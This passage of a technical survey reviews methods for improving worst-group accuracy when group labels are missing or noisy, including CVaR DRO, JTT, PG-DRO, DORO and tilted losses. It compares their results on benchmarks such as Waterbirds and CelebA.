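They use the model to calculate which change in the mix would raise accuracy fastest. For three starting mixes, changing the data in that direction improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance. They picked these mixes because the theory predicted a large difference, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. For one of the three, worst-group accuracy was 36.6% after oversampling to equal groups and 54.1% after oversampling to the calculated mix. The corresponding undersampling result is unusable because the paper reports a mean accuracy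 over groups of 77.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 83.7%, and a mean cannot be lower than its smallest term.

Pan and colleagues tested DFR with an unbalanced retraining set of the same total size as the balanced one. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA stayed about as high, so a developer with few examples of one group may not need to cut all the other groups to the same size.

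## Training for rare groups when group labels are missing or wrong

Group DRO requires labels that identify which training images show waterbirds on land. If nobody has recorded the backgrounds, a developer has to find the examples from rare groups another way. Most substitutes use the loss, assuming that an example is hard for a model because it belongs to a rare group. But examples can be hard for other reasons, and some of these methods do worse than ERM when the validation data also lack group labels.

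### The worst share of the data

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does without groups. The developer chooses a share $\alpha$ of the data and trains for the worst subset of that size:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(h) = \max_{Q \le P/\alpha} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \min_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

The condition $Q \le P/\alpha$ limits each example to at most $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight. The worst $Q$ gives this maximum to the examples with the highest losses, so CVaR is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of the data with the highest losses. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes it as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$. The second form is easier to train with. Only examples with losses above the cut-off $\eta$ contribute to its gradient.

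Suppose eight common examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0, and two rare ones have losses of 0.9 and 1.5. The average loss is 0.56, and the rare group's average is 1.2. With $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR is the mean of the two highest losses, $(2.0+1.5)/2 = 1.75$. It can never be lower than the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fifth of the data. *DORO* (2021) uses this bound to guarantee that, if $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share, a low CVaR means a low loss on every group. But the bound is loose here, because CVaR selects a hard common example and gives no weight to the rare one with a loss of 0.9.

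For the 0–1 loss, a model with error rate $R$ has

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min(1,\; R/\alpha)$$

so it doesn't matter which examples the model gets wrong. Take one model that misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land and nothing else, and another that misclassifies 2% of every group. With $\alpha = 5\%$, their CVaRs are 0.23 and 0.40, so CVaR favours the model with a worst-group accuracy of zero. With $\alpha = 1.2\%$, the rare group's actual share, both have a CVaR of 1 and the objective cannot tell them apart.

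Hu and colleagues showed in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) that DRO over a broad, unstructured set of distributions can return the same classifier as ERM. For smooth losses such as cross-entropy, this result requires further conditions, such as a model flexible enough to fit each input separately. Group DRO avoids the problem because it can only reweight whole groups, not the individual examples the model gets wrong.

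### Learning from another model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (2021), or JTT, trains a first model with ERM and regularisation, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model that gives them more weight. If the first model used only the background, it would misclassify the 56 waterbirds on land and the roughly 184 landbirds on water. A weight of 19 would then make both backgrounds about equally common behind each kind of bird, because the original split between backgrounds is 95:5.

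In practice, the first model's errors only partly match the rare groups. If the model trains for too long, it fits every example and leaves no errors to collect. The developer therefore has to choose its training time and the weight, normally using a small validation set with group labels.

*Learning from Failure* (2020), or LfF, trains two networks at the same time and makes the first one deliberately biased. The biased network uses generalised cross-entropy, because this loss's weaker response to implausible labels also makes the network rely on the easy, misleading feature. The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy with the weights

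$$w_i = \frac{\ell_i^{\text{biased}}}{\ell_i^{\text{biased}} + \ell_i^{\text{second}}}$$

where both losses are cross-entropies. Suppose the biased network gives a waterbird on land a 5% probability of being a waterbird, and the second network gives it 50%. Its weight is $3.00/(3.00+0.69) = 0.81$. For a waterbird on water, with probabilities of 95% and 80%, the weight is 0.19. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, classes this as "be different" supervision. It works only if the biased network learns the feature that the developer wants the second one to avoid.

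### Estimating the groups

Other methods estimate the groups and then train as if the estimates were correct. GEORGE (2020) clusters a trained network's features within each class and runs group DRO on the clusters. EIIL (2021) looks for a division of the data into "environments" such that no single classifier is best in all of them, then trains a model to work well in every environment.

An image can also belong partly to two groups, for example if it shows a bird on a shore. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a classifier to recognise the background from a small set of labelled images. Its probabilities $\hat q_{ig}$ then divide each training image between groups:

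$$\min_h \max_g \Bigl\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i \hat q_{ig}\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\Bigr\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i \hat q_{ig}$$

PG-DRO counts each example towards every group in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group. A landbird whose background is water with probability 60% counts as 0.6 of a landbird on water and 0.4 of a landbird on land. The table gives worst-group accuracies when the validation set has group labels. SSA, from 2022, also predicts the missing group labels.

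| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| CVaR DRO | Validation | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| LfF | Validation | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| EIIL | Validation | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| SSA | Validation | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| PG-DRO | Validation | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 88.7% |

SSA and PG-DRO use the validation labels to learn to predict which group an example belongs to, while the methods above them use the labels only to choose settings. Predicting groups seems to be a much better use of the same labels. With labels for only 5% of the validation set, or about 60 images on Waterbirds, PG-DRO reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA. Group DRO, by comparison, used 5,994 labelled images on Waterbirds.

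### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues tested how algorithms perform without group labels. Their benchmark covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets: six of photographs, three of text (including clinical notes) and three of chest X-rays. They tried 16 random settings for each algorithm on each dataset, then repeated the best with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models in total, including those in runs with some or all group labels.

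Without group labels, methods that need groups treat each class as a group. Group DRO then minimises the worst class's loss, and DFR, which retrains the last layer, balances classes instead of groups. Yang and colleagues report results for 17 of the algorithms in this setting, and the table gives worst-group accuracy for nine of them. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are X-ray collections, and Living17 has 17 classes of animals, with test images from subtypes absent from training.

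| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | MIMIC-CXR | Living17 | Mean of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 66.4% | 68.6% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| LfF | 75.0% | 53.0% | 13.7% | 57.3% | 62.2% | 26.4% | 52.9% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5% | 60.2% | 50.2% | 48.2% | 68.0% | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 65.1% | 64.9% | 28.3% | 60.1% |
| Class weights | 71.9% | 69.6% | 73.7% | 64.2% | 67.0% | 27.7% | 63.6% |
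| Balanced softmax | 74.1% | 69.6% | 73.8% | 63.6% | 67.6% | 28.6% | 64.4% |
| Group DRO on classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 64.1% | 67.4% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| Classifier retraining | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 65.4% | 68.1% | 31.1% | 66.1% |
| DFR on classes | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 67.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Of the methods designed for missing group labels, LfF and CVaR DRO did worse than ERM on average, and JTT did only 0.2 points better. Simple class balancing helped rare groups more than any of these methods, but it did not help everywhere. Three datasets (CheXpert, Waterbirds and CelebA) account for more than 90% of DFR's total gain over ERM, and CheXpert alone accounts for 60% of group DRO's.

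DFR's result on Waterbirds probably overstates how well it works without group labels. DFR normally retrains on held-out images, and the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are already balanced, so balancing the classes there also balances the groups. Classifier retraining reached only 76.3%.

The gains occurred under spurious correlation and class imbalance. Under attribute imbalance, as in MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, no method beat ERM by more than half a point. When attributes were absent from training, methods that gained slightly on one dataset lost on another. For example, group DRO gained 3.4 points on Living17 but lost 3.9 on NICO++.

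To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the classes either while training the features or while training the last layer. The figures are percentage-point changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

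Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, the ERM features are already good enough, but the last layer uses them badly. Under attribute imbalance, the features seem to need improving. The 1.1-point gain, which Yang and colleagues call notable, is small compared with the other two gains. Larger and more varied pretraining data consistently improved worst-group accuracy, which also suggests that feature quality limits what reweighting can achieve.

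Group labels still matter. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) quote the benchmark's results for group DRO with true groups as 89.0% on CelebA and 78.6% on Waterbirds. Using classes instead of true groups lowered the results by 21 points on CelebA and about five on Waterbirds.

### Choosing a model without group labels

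Developers usually stop training at the point of highest validation accuracy, which favours models that neglect rare groups. Yang and colleagues compared several stopping criteria with an oracle that picks the point with the highest worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each criterion lost, averaged over six datasets.

| Criterion on validation data | Average | CelebA | CheXpert |
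|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Highest worst-class F1 | 5.1 | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| Highest AUROC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

Worst-class accuracy can be computed from class labels alone. It works well if the worst group makes up much of its class. But on CelebA, blond men are only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in the validation set, so a model that misclassifies all of them can still be 94% accurate on the blond class.

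It is harder to assess how well the other settings can be chosen without validation group labels. When Yang and colleagues used worst-class accuracy to choose these too, results were on average less than two points worse than with the group labels. But JTT reached 81.1% on CelebA in Ghosal and Li's comparison, which had validation group labels, and 48.3% in Yang and colleagues' benchmark without them. The set-ups differ, but an easier test cannot explain JTT's higher score, because ERM did ten points worse in Ghosal and Li's comparison than in the benchmark. A small average difference across many datasets and methods can therefore hide a heavy dependence on validation group labels in a few cases.

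### Worst-group accuracy against precision

Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. In the benchmark, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in the worst case. A hypothetical test on 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, shows how this happens:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sick patients | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy on healthy patients | 98% | 80% |
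| Sick patients flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 18 | 180 |
| Precision for "sick" | 74% | 31% |

If sick and healthy patients are the two groups, Model 2 has the higher worst-group accuracy, but more than two thirds of its alarms are false. Part of this trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision, which Yang and colleagues call fundamental, comes from moving the decision threshold, as class balancing does implicitly. A model that separates sick from healthy patients better could improve both.

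### Errors in the group labels

Some group labels may be wrong. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where the class labels are correct but a share $p$ of the attribute labels, such as "land" or "water", is flipped at random.

Small error rates in group labels do a lot of damage because the common groups are so much larger than the rare ones. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 images contains 20 waterbirds on land, 20 landbirds on water, and 480 of each bird on its usual background. If 5% of the background labels are wrong, 19 of the 20 waterbirds on land are still labelled correctly, but 24 waterbirds on water are mislabelled as being on land. More than half of the 43 images labelled as waterbirds on land are therefore wrong. Downsampling all four labelled groups to 43 images each produces a set in which only 11%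 of images are truly waterbirds on land, instead of the intended 25%.

In general, let $\pi_0$ be the true share of each rare group, and assume that the two classes are equally common. The labelled share is

$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\bigl(\tfrac12-\pi_0\bigr)$$

and the true share after downsampling is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\pi_0^{(p)}} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\bigl(\tfrac12-\pi_0^{(p)}\bigr)}$$

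With $\pi_0 = 2\%$, this gives 25% without errors, 11% at $p = 5\%$, 7% at $p = 10\%$ and 4% at $p = 20\%$. At $p = 50\%$ it returns to 2%, so downsampling does not help. For a linear classifier with squared loss and symmetric groups, Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily to that of ERM as $p$ rises. Upweighting fails in the same way, since with unlimited data it is equivalent to downsampling.

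They then retrained the last layers of networks on real data with flipped attribute labels. They chose the settings using a set with correct group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and "no correction" means retraining without any weights.

| Dataset and method | No errors | 5% | 10% | 20% | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, downsampling | 86.1% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 78.8% | 44.3% |
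| CelebA, upweighting | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% | 44.3% |
| MultiNLI, downsampling | 73.2% | 68.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% | 65.4% |
| MultiNLI, upweighting | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 65.4% |
| Waterbirds, downsampling | 92.1% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Waterbirds, upweighting | 90.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 87.4% |

A 10% error rate removes nearly all the benefit on MultiNLI. It does no harm on Waterbirds, because the retraining images again came from the balanced validation set.

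CelebA lies in between because its classes are unequal. If the gender labels were completely random, balancing the four labelled groups would still balance blond and dark hair. Accuracy should therefore fall towards the roughly 74% achieved by class balancing, rather than the 44% achieved without correction. The theorem gives ERM as the limit only because it assumes equal classes.

Stromberg and colleagues propose ignoring the group labels in training. Their method, RAD-UW, first trains a linear classifier on the network's features with a strong L1 penalty, which is meant to make the classifier rely only on the misleading feature. It then trains a second classifier with more weight on the examples the first one misclassified, as in JTT.

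RAD-UW reached 83.5% on CelebA, 68.5% on MultiNLI and 92.5% on Waterbirds. The paper's claim that it beats methods that use group labels when only 5% of those labels are wrong is too strong. At that error rate, RAD-UW won only on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where the errors do no harm. Downsampling or upweighting still did slightly better on CelebA, MultiNLI and the coloured digits of CMNIST. At 10% errors, RAD-UW was ahead on CelebA and MultiNLI. It also uses the clean set to choose its settings, and Stromberg and colleagues leave open how to tune it without one.

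### Inferred groups in 2026

Recent methods still mostly combine estimated groups with some true group labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much closer an example's features are to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. It splits the training data at the median of this margin and penalises differences in loss between the two halves. It then saves several versions of the network, retrains the last layer of each on validation data with group labels, and keeps the best.

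ProME averages 87.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that uses the same labels. But the inferred halves may contribute little to this gain. About 5% of the Waterbirds images have the unusual background, so even a perfect median split would raise their share in one half to only 10%. In a matched experiment, taking the margins from the network being trained instead of a fixed one raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9%. After last-layer retraining, the two versions were nearly equal, at 90.6% with the fixed network and 90.3% with the one being trained.

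Estimated groups have had a clearer effect on tabular data. TabPFN-3, a network pretrained on many synthetic tables, takes the labelled training rows as input and predicts a new row's class by weighting their labels, without further training. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated data with two common groups of 45% each and two rare groups of 5% each. For a typical row from a common group, TabPFN-3 placed 97% of the weight on training rows from the same group, compared with 23% for a typical row from a rare group.

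The method, DR-TFM, clusters the network's features within each class, treats the clusters as groups, and applies group DRO to a component that adjusts the weighting and contains 0.016% of the network's parameters. This raised the rare groups' figure to 56%. The next table gives worst-group accuracy for small networks trained from scratch, averaged over five public datasets on topics such as income, bank marketing and loan defaults.

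| Model and training | Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, ERM | None | 44.7% |
| Small network, CVaR DRO | None | 45.6% |
| Small network, JTT | None | 47.2% |
| Small network, GEORGE | Estimated | 62.9% |
| Small network, group DRO | True | 71.8% |
| TabPFN-3, unchanged | None | 47.9% |
| TabPFN-3, DR-TFM | Estimated | 72.6% |
| TabPFN-3, DR-TFM | True | 73.7% |

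DR-TFM with estimated groups scores slightly higher than group DRO with true groups, but the two methods also use different underlying models. On the same pretrained model, estimated groups score 1.1 points lower than true ones, a small loss for not needing group labels. Part of DR-TFM's 25-point gain over unchanged TabPFN-3 probably comes from balancing the classes, since DR-TFM forms its clusters within each class. CVaR DRO and JTT again improve little on ERM.

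The result depends on the number of clusters. The average was 72.6% with two per class, which an automatic criterion chose every time, and 61.4% with eight. Estimated groups can also make results worse. DR-TFM lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9% in predicting income on census data from Massachusetts, and from 71.9% to 66.4% when Kim and colleagues trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan. Using the true groups restored the accuracy on Michigan, so Kim and colleagues suspect that the clusters did not match the groups in the test data. A developer without group labels might not notice the drop, because DR-TFM also uses the estimated groups to choose the final model.

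## When wrong labels and rare groups occur together

Methods for rare groups usually raise the weight of examples with high losses, while methods for wrong labels usually lower it. A dataset with both problems needs both adjustments, but a high loss alone does not show whether an example is mislabelled or belongs to a rare group. For example, a network that classifies birds mostly by background will have a high loss on both a correctly labelled waterbird on land and a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird", because the land background predicts "landbird" in both cases.

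### Tilted losses

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, put the two strategies into one formula. For $N$ examples with losses $\ell_i$, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\ell_i}\Bigr)$$

The number $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the average loss of ERM. A very large positive $t$ gives the highest loss in the dataset, and a very large negative $t$ gives the lowest. During training, each example's gradient has a weight proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$. With losses of 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 3, the weights are:

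| Tilt | Each example with loss 0.1 | Loss 1 | Loss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t=-1$ | 41% | 17% | 2% |
| $t \to 0$ (ERM) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| $t=1$ | 4% | 11% | 80% |

A positive tilt is right if the last example is a waterbird on land, but a negative tilt is right if the example is mislabelled, so no single value of $t$ suits a dataset that contains both kinds of example.

Li and colleagues therefore also tilt at two levels. They compute a loss for each group $g$ with tilt $\tau$, then combine the groups with tilt $t$:

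$$R_g = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}e^{\tau\ell_i}\Bigr), \qquad J = \frac{1}{t}\log\Bigl(\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,e^{tR_g}\Bigr)$$

A negative $\tau$ gives less weight to examples whose loss is high relative to the rest of their group, and a positive $t$ gives more weight to groups whose overall loss is high. Suppose a common group has three correctly labelled examples with losses of 0.1 each and one mislabelled example with a loss of 3, while a rare group has two correctly labelled examples with losses of 1 each.

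| Objective | Common, correct | Common, mislabelled | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Tilt of 2 on all examples | 1% | 96% | 4% |
| Tilt of −2 on all examples | 90% | 0.1% | 10% |
| $\tau=-2$ within groups, $t=2$ across them | 31% | 0.03% | 69% |

Li and colleagues tested this on a dataset for predicting where an HIV enzyme cuts proteins, treating the two classes as the groups. They reduced the rare class to one example for every 20 common ones and shuffled the labels of 30% of the data. The table gives accuracy on the rare class.

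| Method | Clean labels | 30% shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.3% | 24.0% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 50.3% | 32.4% |
| A DRO method without groups | 62.2% | 5.1% |
| Focal loss | 80.6% | 56.5% |
| Two-level tilting | 83.6% | 77.8% |

The DRO method did 12 points better than ERM on clean labels but 19 points worse on noisy ones. Generalised cross-entropy, which is robust to wrong labels, helped a little with the noise but did not help with the imbalance.

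Whether two-level tilting works depends on how the label errors arise. Shuffling keeps the class sizes the same, so only about 29% of the examples labelled as rare actually belonged to the common class. If each label had an independent 30% chance of being flipped, that share would be about 90%. A negative tilt within the rare class would then favour the mislabelled examples, because they would be the majority.

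### Rare-group methods on wrong labels

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues examined why DRO without groups often does worse than ERM. They trained a small network on 5,049 records from COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Under two versions of DRO, one of them CVaR, test accuracy was lower than under ERM and fluctuated during training. After they removed the 1,000 records that an ERM model fitted worst, in five rounds of 200, DRO became stable and accurate.

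That alone doesn't prove that the removed records were faulty, since discarding the hardest fifth of any dataset leaves an easier one. Zhai and colleagues got stronger evidence by flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned set, which barely affected ERM but made both versions of DRO inaccurate and unstable again.

Methods that collect a first model's mistakes, such as JTT, have the same weakness. Suppose the first model uses only the background, and 10% of the Waterbirds labels are flipped at random. Its mistakes include about 456 mislabelled images from the common groups and 216 correctly labelled images from the rare ones. At 30% noise, 89% of the mistakes are mislabelled images.

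Training the first model with a noise-robust loss does not solve this. As Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, a model that doesn't fit the wrong labels makes predictions that differ from them, so the mislabelled examples still count as its "mistakes".

Group DRO is vulnerable to label noise even when it has group labels. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped training labels at random. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 72.9% with 10% noise and to 52.2% with 30% noise. On CelebA, it fell from 89.3% to 54.8% with 30% noise.

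Errors in class labels can also put examples in the wrong group. If a developer forms the groups from the recorded labels, 10% noise moves about 350 landbirds on land into the group "waterbird on land", where only 50 real waterbirds remain. Group DRO would then give extra weight to a group in which 87% of the labels are wrong.

### Trimming the highest losses

DORO, the remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose, discards a small share $\varepsilon$ of the data before looking for the worst subset:

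$$\min_h \; \min_{P'} \; \max_{Q\le P'/\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

Here $P'$ ranges over all ways of discarding a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data. Discarding the examples with the highest losses is always the best choice, so the algorithm sorts each batch by loss, drops the top $\varepsilon$ and applies CVaR, or another form of DRO, to the rest.

In the earlier CVaR example, the three highest of the ten losses were 2.0 for a common example and 1.5 and 0.9 for the two rare ones. Suppose the common example has a wrong label. With $\varepsilon = 10\%$ and $\alpha = 20\%$, DORO drops that example and gives all the weight to the rare ones. With $\varepsilon = 20\%$, DORO also drops a rare example.

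| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Trimming helped on all three datasets, though on COMPAS the result was only 0.3 points above ERM. Zhai and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings and the final model, and found no satisfactory way to choose without them. Training also remained unstable. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was 21 points for CVaR, 17 for DORO and 9 for ERM.

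The best $\varepsilon$ on CelebA was 0.5%, which Zhai and colleagues suspect is close to the dataset's true noise rate. Another explanation is that more trimming could discard much of the smallest group, which makes up only about 0.8% of the data.

The theory does not rule this out. If the mean squared loss is at most $\sigma^2$, the paper's bound on the worst group's loss is at least $3\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}/\alpha$, or about $27\sigma$ with these values for CelebA. But the limit on the mean squared loss already implies that a group with a share $\alpha$ of the data has an average loss of at most $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is $11\sigma$ here, so the bound adds no information. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also argues that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating the mean of data with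 outliers.

### Noise detection on rare groups

The opposite failure occurs when a method for handling wrong labels is applied to data with rare groups. In *Learning with Noisy Labels over Imbalanced Subpopulations*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) flipped labels in Waterbirds and CelebA and tested DivideMix's rule for finding wrong labels, which treats a small loss as a sign that the label is correct. On Waterbirds, the rule was much worse at separating correct from wrong labels in the rare groups than in the common ones. It tended to reject correct labels on rare examples, which made the imbalance worse.

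Chen and colleagues replace the loss with local label consistency, the fraction of an image's nearest neighbours in the network's feature space that have the same recorded label. They use this score to blend each recorded label with the network's prediction, as DivideMix does, then train on the examples with the highest losses relative to the corrected labels. For a fair comparison, they trained the DivideMix rule the same way as their own method, but without the focus on high losses. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

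| Method | Waterbirds, 25% noise | 30% | 35% | 40% | CelebA, 20% noise | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.6% | 53.0% | 64.2% | 48.3% | 28.9% | 20.0% |
| DivideMix rule | 55.6% | 54.7% | 47.8% | Did not converge | 28.9% | 20.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 70.6% | 69.3% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 34.4% | 28.3% |

The figures are erratic. ERM's result on Waterbirds rises by almost 16 points as the noise increases from 25% to 35%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a regularising effect of the noise, but it could also be chance. The advantage of their own method is more consistent.

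The order of the steps seems to matter. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, training on the examples with the highest losses added 4.9 points after the labels had been corrected using their neighbours, but only 0.6 points after they had been corrected with the DivideMix rule.

In Waterbirds, neighbours are useful for checking labels only if the features describe the bird. If the features encoded only the background, about 98% of the neighbours of a waterbird on land would be landbirds, and its correct label would look wrong.

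### Noise-robust losses and unequal classes

Losses designed for noisy labels can also help some subpopulations while harming others. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data via Fairness Regularizer*, trained networks to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad classes, each containing five subpopulations such as beavers and dolphins. The largest subpopulation had 100 times as many images as the smallest, and 25.6% of the labels were wrong.

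One study compared cross-entropy with label smoothing and peer loss. Label smoothing moves part of the target probability from the recorded class to the others, and peer loss subtracts the loss on randomly mismatched images and labels. Label smoothing improved accuracy on the subpopulations where cross-entropy was already accurate, but its accuracy on many of the others was close to zero. Peer loss tended to raise accuracy where cross-entropy did poorly and lower it where cross-entropy did well.

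Their fairness regulariser adds a penalty for gaps between groups:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(h(x),\tilde y)\bigr] + \lambda\sum_g\bigl|\bar p_g-\bar p\bigr|$$

Here $\bar p_g$ is the average probability the network gives to the recorded labels in group $g$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all the data. This probability serves as a proxy for accuracy. A pretrained network or a clustering algorithm can form the groups, so group labels are not needed.

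The table shows accuracy on a class-balanced test set for CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 20% wrong labels. The regulariser used two groups, formed by a pretrained network.

| Loss | Errors favour common classes | With regulariser | Errors spread evenly | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60.0% | 65.1% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Label smoothing | 59.1% | 60.3% | 65.7% | 62.4% |
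| Peer loss | 54.2% | 54.4% | 42.1% | 59.0% |
| Logit adjustment | 68.2% | 72.2% | 50.3% | 52.4% |

The type of label error matters more than the regulariser. Logit adjustment beats cross-entropy by eight points when most errors go to common classes and loses by more than 11 when errors spread evenly. The smallest class has 50 images. When errors spread evenly, it keeps 40 of them and gains about 275 from other classes, so 87% of the images with its label are mislabelled. When most errors go to common classes, only about a quarter are. An adjustment that favours rare classes probably amplifies these errors once the network starts to memorise them.

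The regulariser helps in most settings, but on Clothing1M its default strength raised the best accuracy of each loss by at most 0.3 points. It also helped little on CIFAR-100 with 100 groups, which Wei and colleagues attribute to batches of 128 images containing only about one image per group.

A more basic problem is that the regulariser measures agreement with recorded labels, not true ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong in one group and 40% in another, a perfect classifier agrees with 90% of the recorded labels in the first group and 60% in the second. The regulariser penalises this gap, which a model can close by memorising wrong labels in the noisier group.

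### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Waterbirds has label errors of its own. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) found that some landbirds were labelled "waterbird" because of similar species names. A text search probably caused these errors. *Just Train Twice* lists "tern" among the names that count as waterbirds, and a search for "tern" would also match "eastern" and "western". It would therefore catch the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood pewee, all landbirds. Some background photographs also contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could show a waterbird too.

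Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the images with extra birds. ERM then reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the 60% Sagawa and colleagues had reported. Group DRO reached 89.3%, less than nine points above ERM. In comparisons on the original dataset, its lead is usually more than 20 points. MaskTune hides the parts of each image that a trained network relies on most, then trains the network for one more epoch. It reached 86.4% without group labels.

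The corrections may not explain the whole 21-point rise, because the 60% comes from another paper's training runs, and ERM's results on the original images range from 60% to 69% in the studies described earlier. Group DRO also scores almost five points higher, at 94.1%, on the corrected version that Jo and colleagues used in their study of shifted groups.

The species errors also limit the score a good model can get. Birds labelled "waterbird" make up 23% of the training images, or roughly 46 of the 200 species in the source collection if all species are about equally common. Three mislabelled species would then make up 6–7% of the "waterbirds", and a classifier that recognised every bird correctly would score only about 93% on the original test images labelled "waterbird". Many methods score between 90% and 92% on Waterbirds, so small differences between them may reflect how well they reproduce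 these errors.

Other errors probably matter less. According to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), about 4% of the species labels in the source collection are wrong, but a bird labelled as the wrong kind of gull is still correctly labelled as a waterbird. The background labels are also imperfect. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) shows "water" scenes dominated by vegetation or sand and "land" scenes with a lot of water. Waterbirds was the only dataset in that paper on which group DRO did better with estimated groups than with the official ones.

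### Information that separates rare from wrong

Since the loss cannot separate rare examples from mislabelled ones, a method needs another source of information. Features are the easiest to obtain. Stromberg and colleagues replace each label with the majority label among the image's nearest neighbours, then apply RAD, their earlier method for correcting the last layer without group labels. This works well when label errors are random, because most of an image's neighbours still have the correct label. It also requires good features, which they took from a network trained on clean labels. Features learned without any labels would also avoid the errors, but they may encode the background as strongly as the bird.

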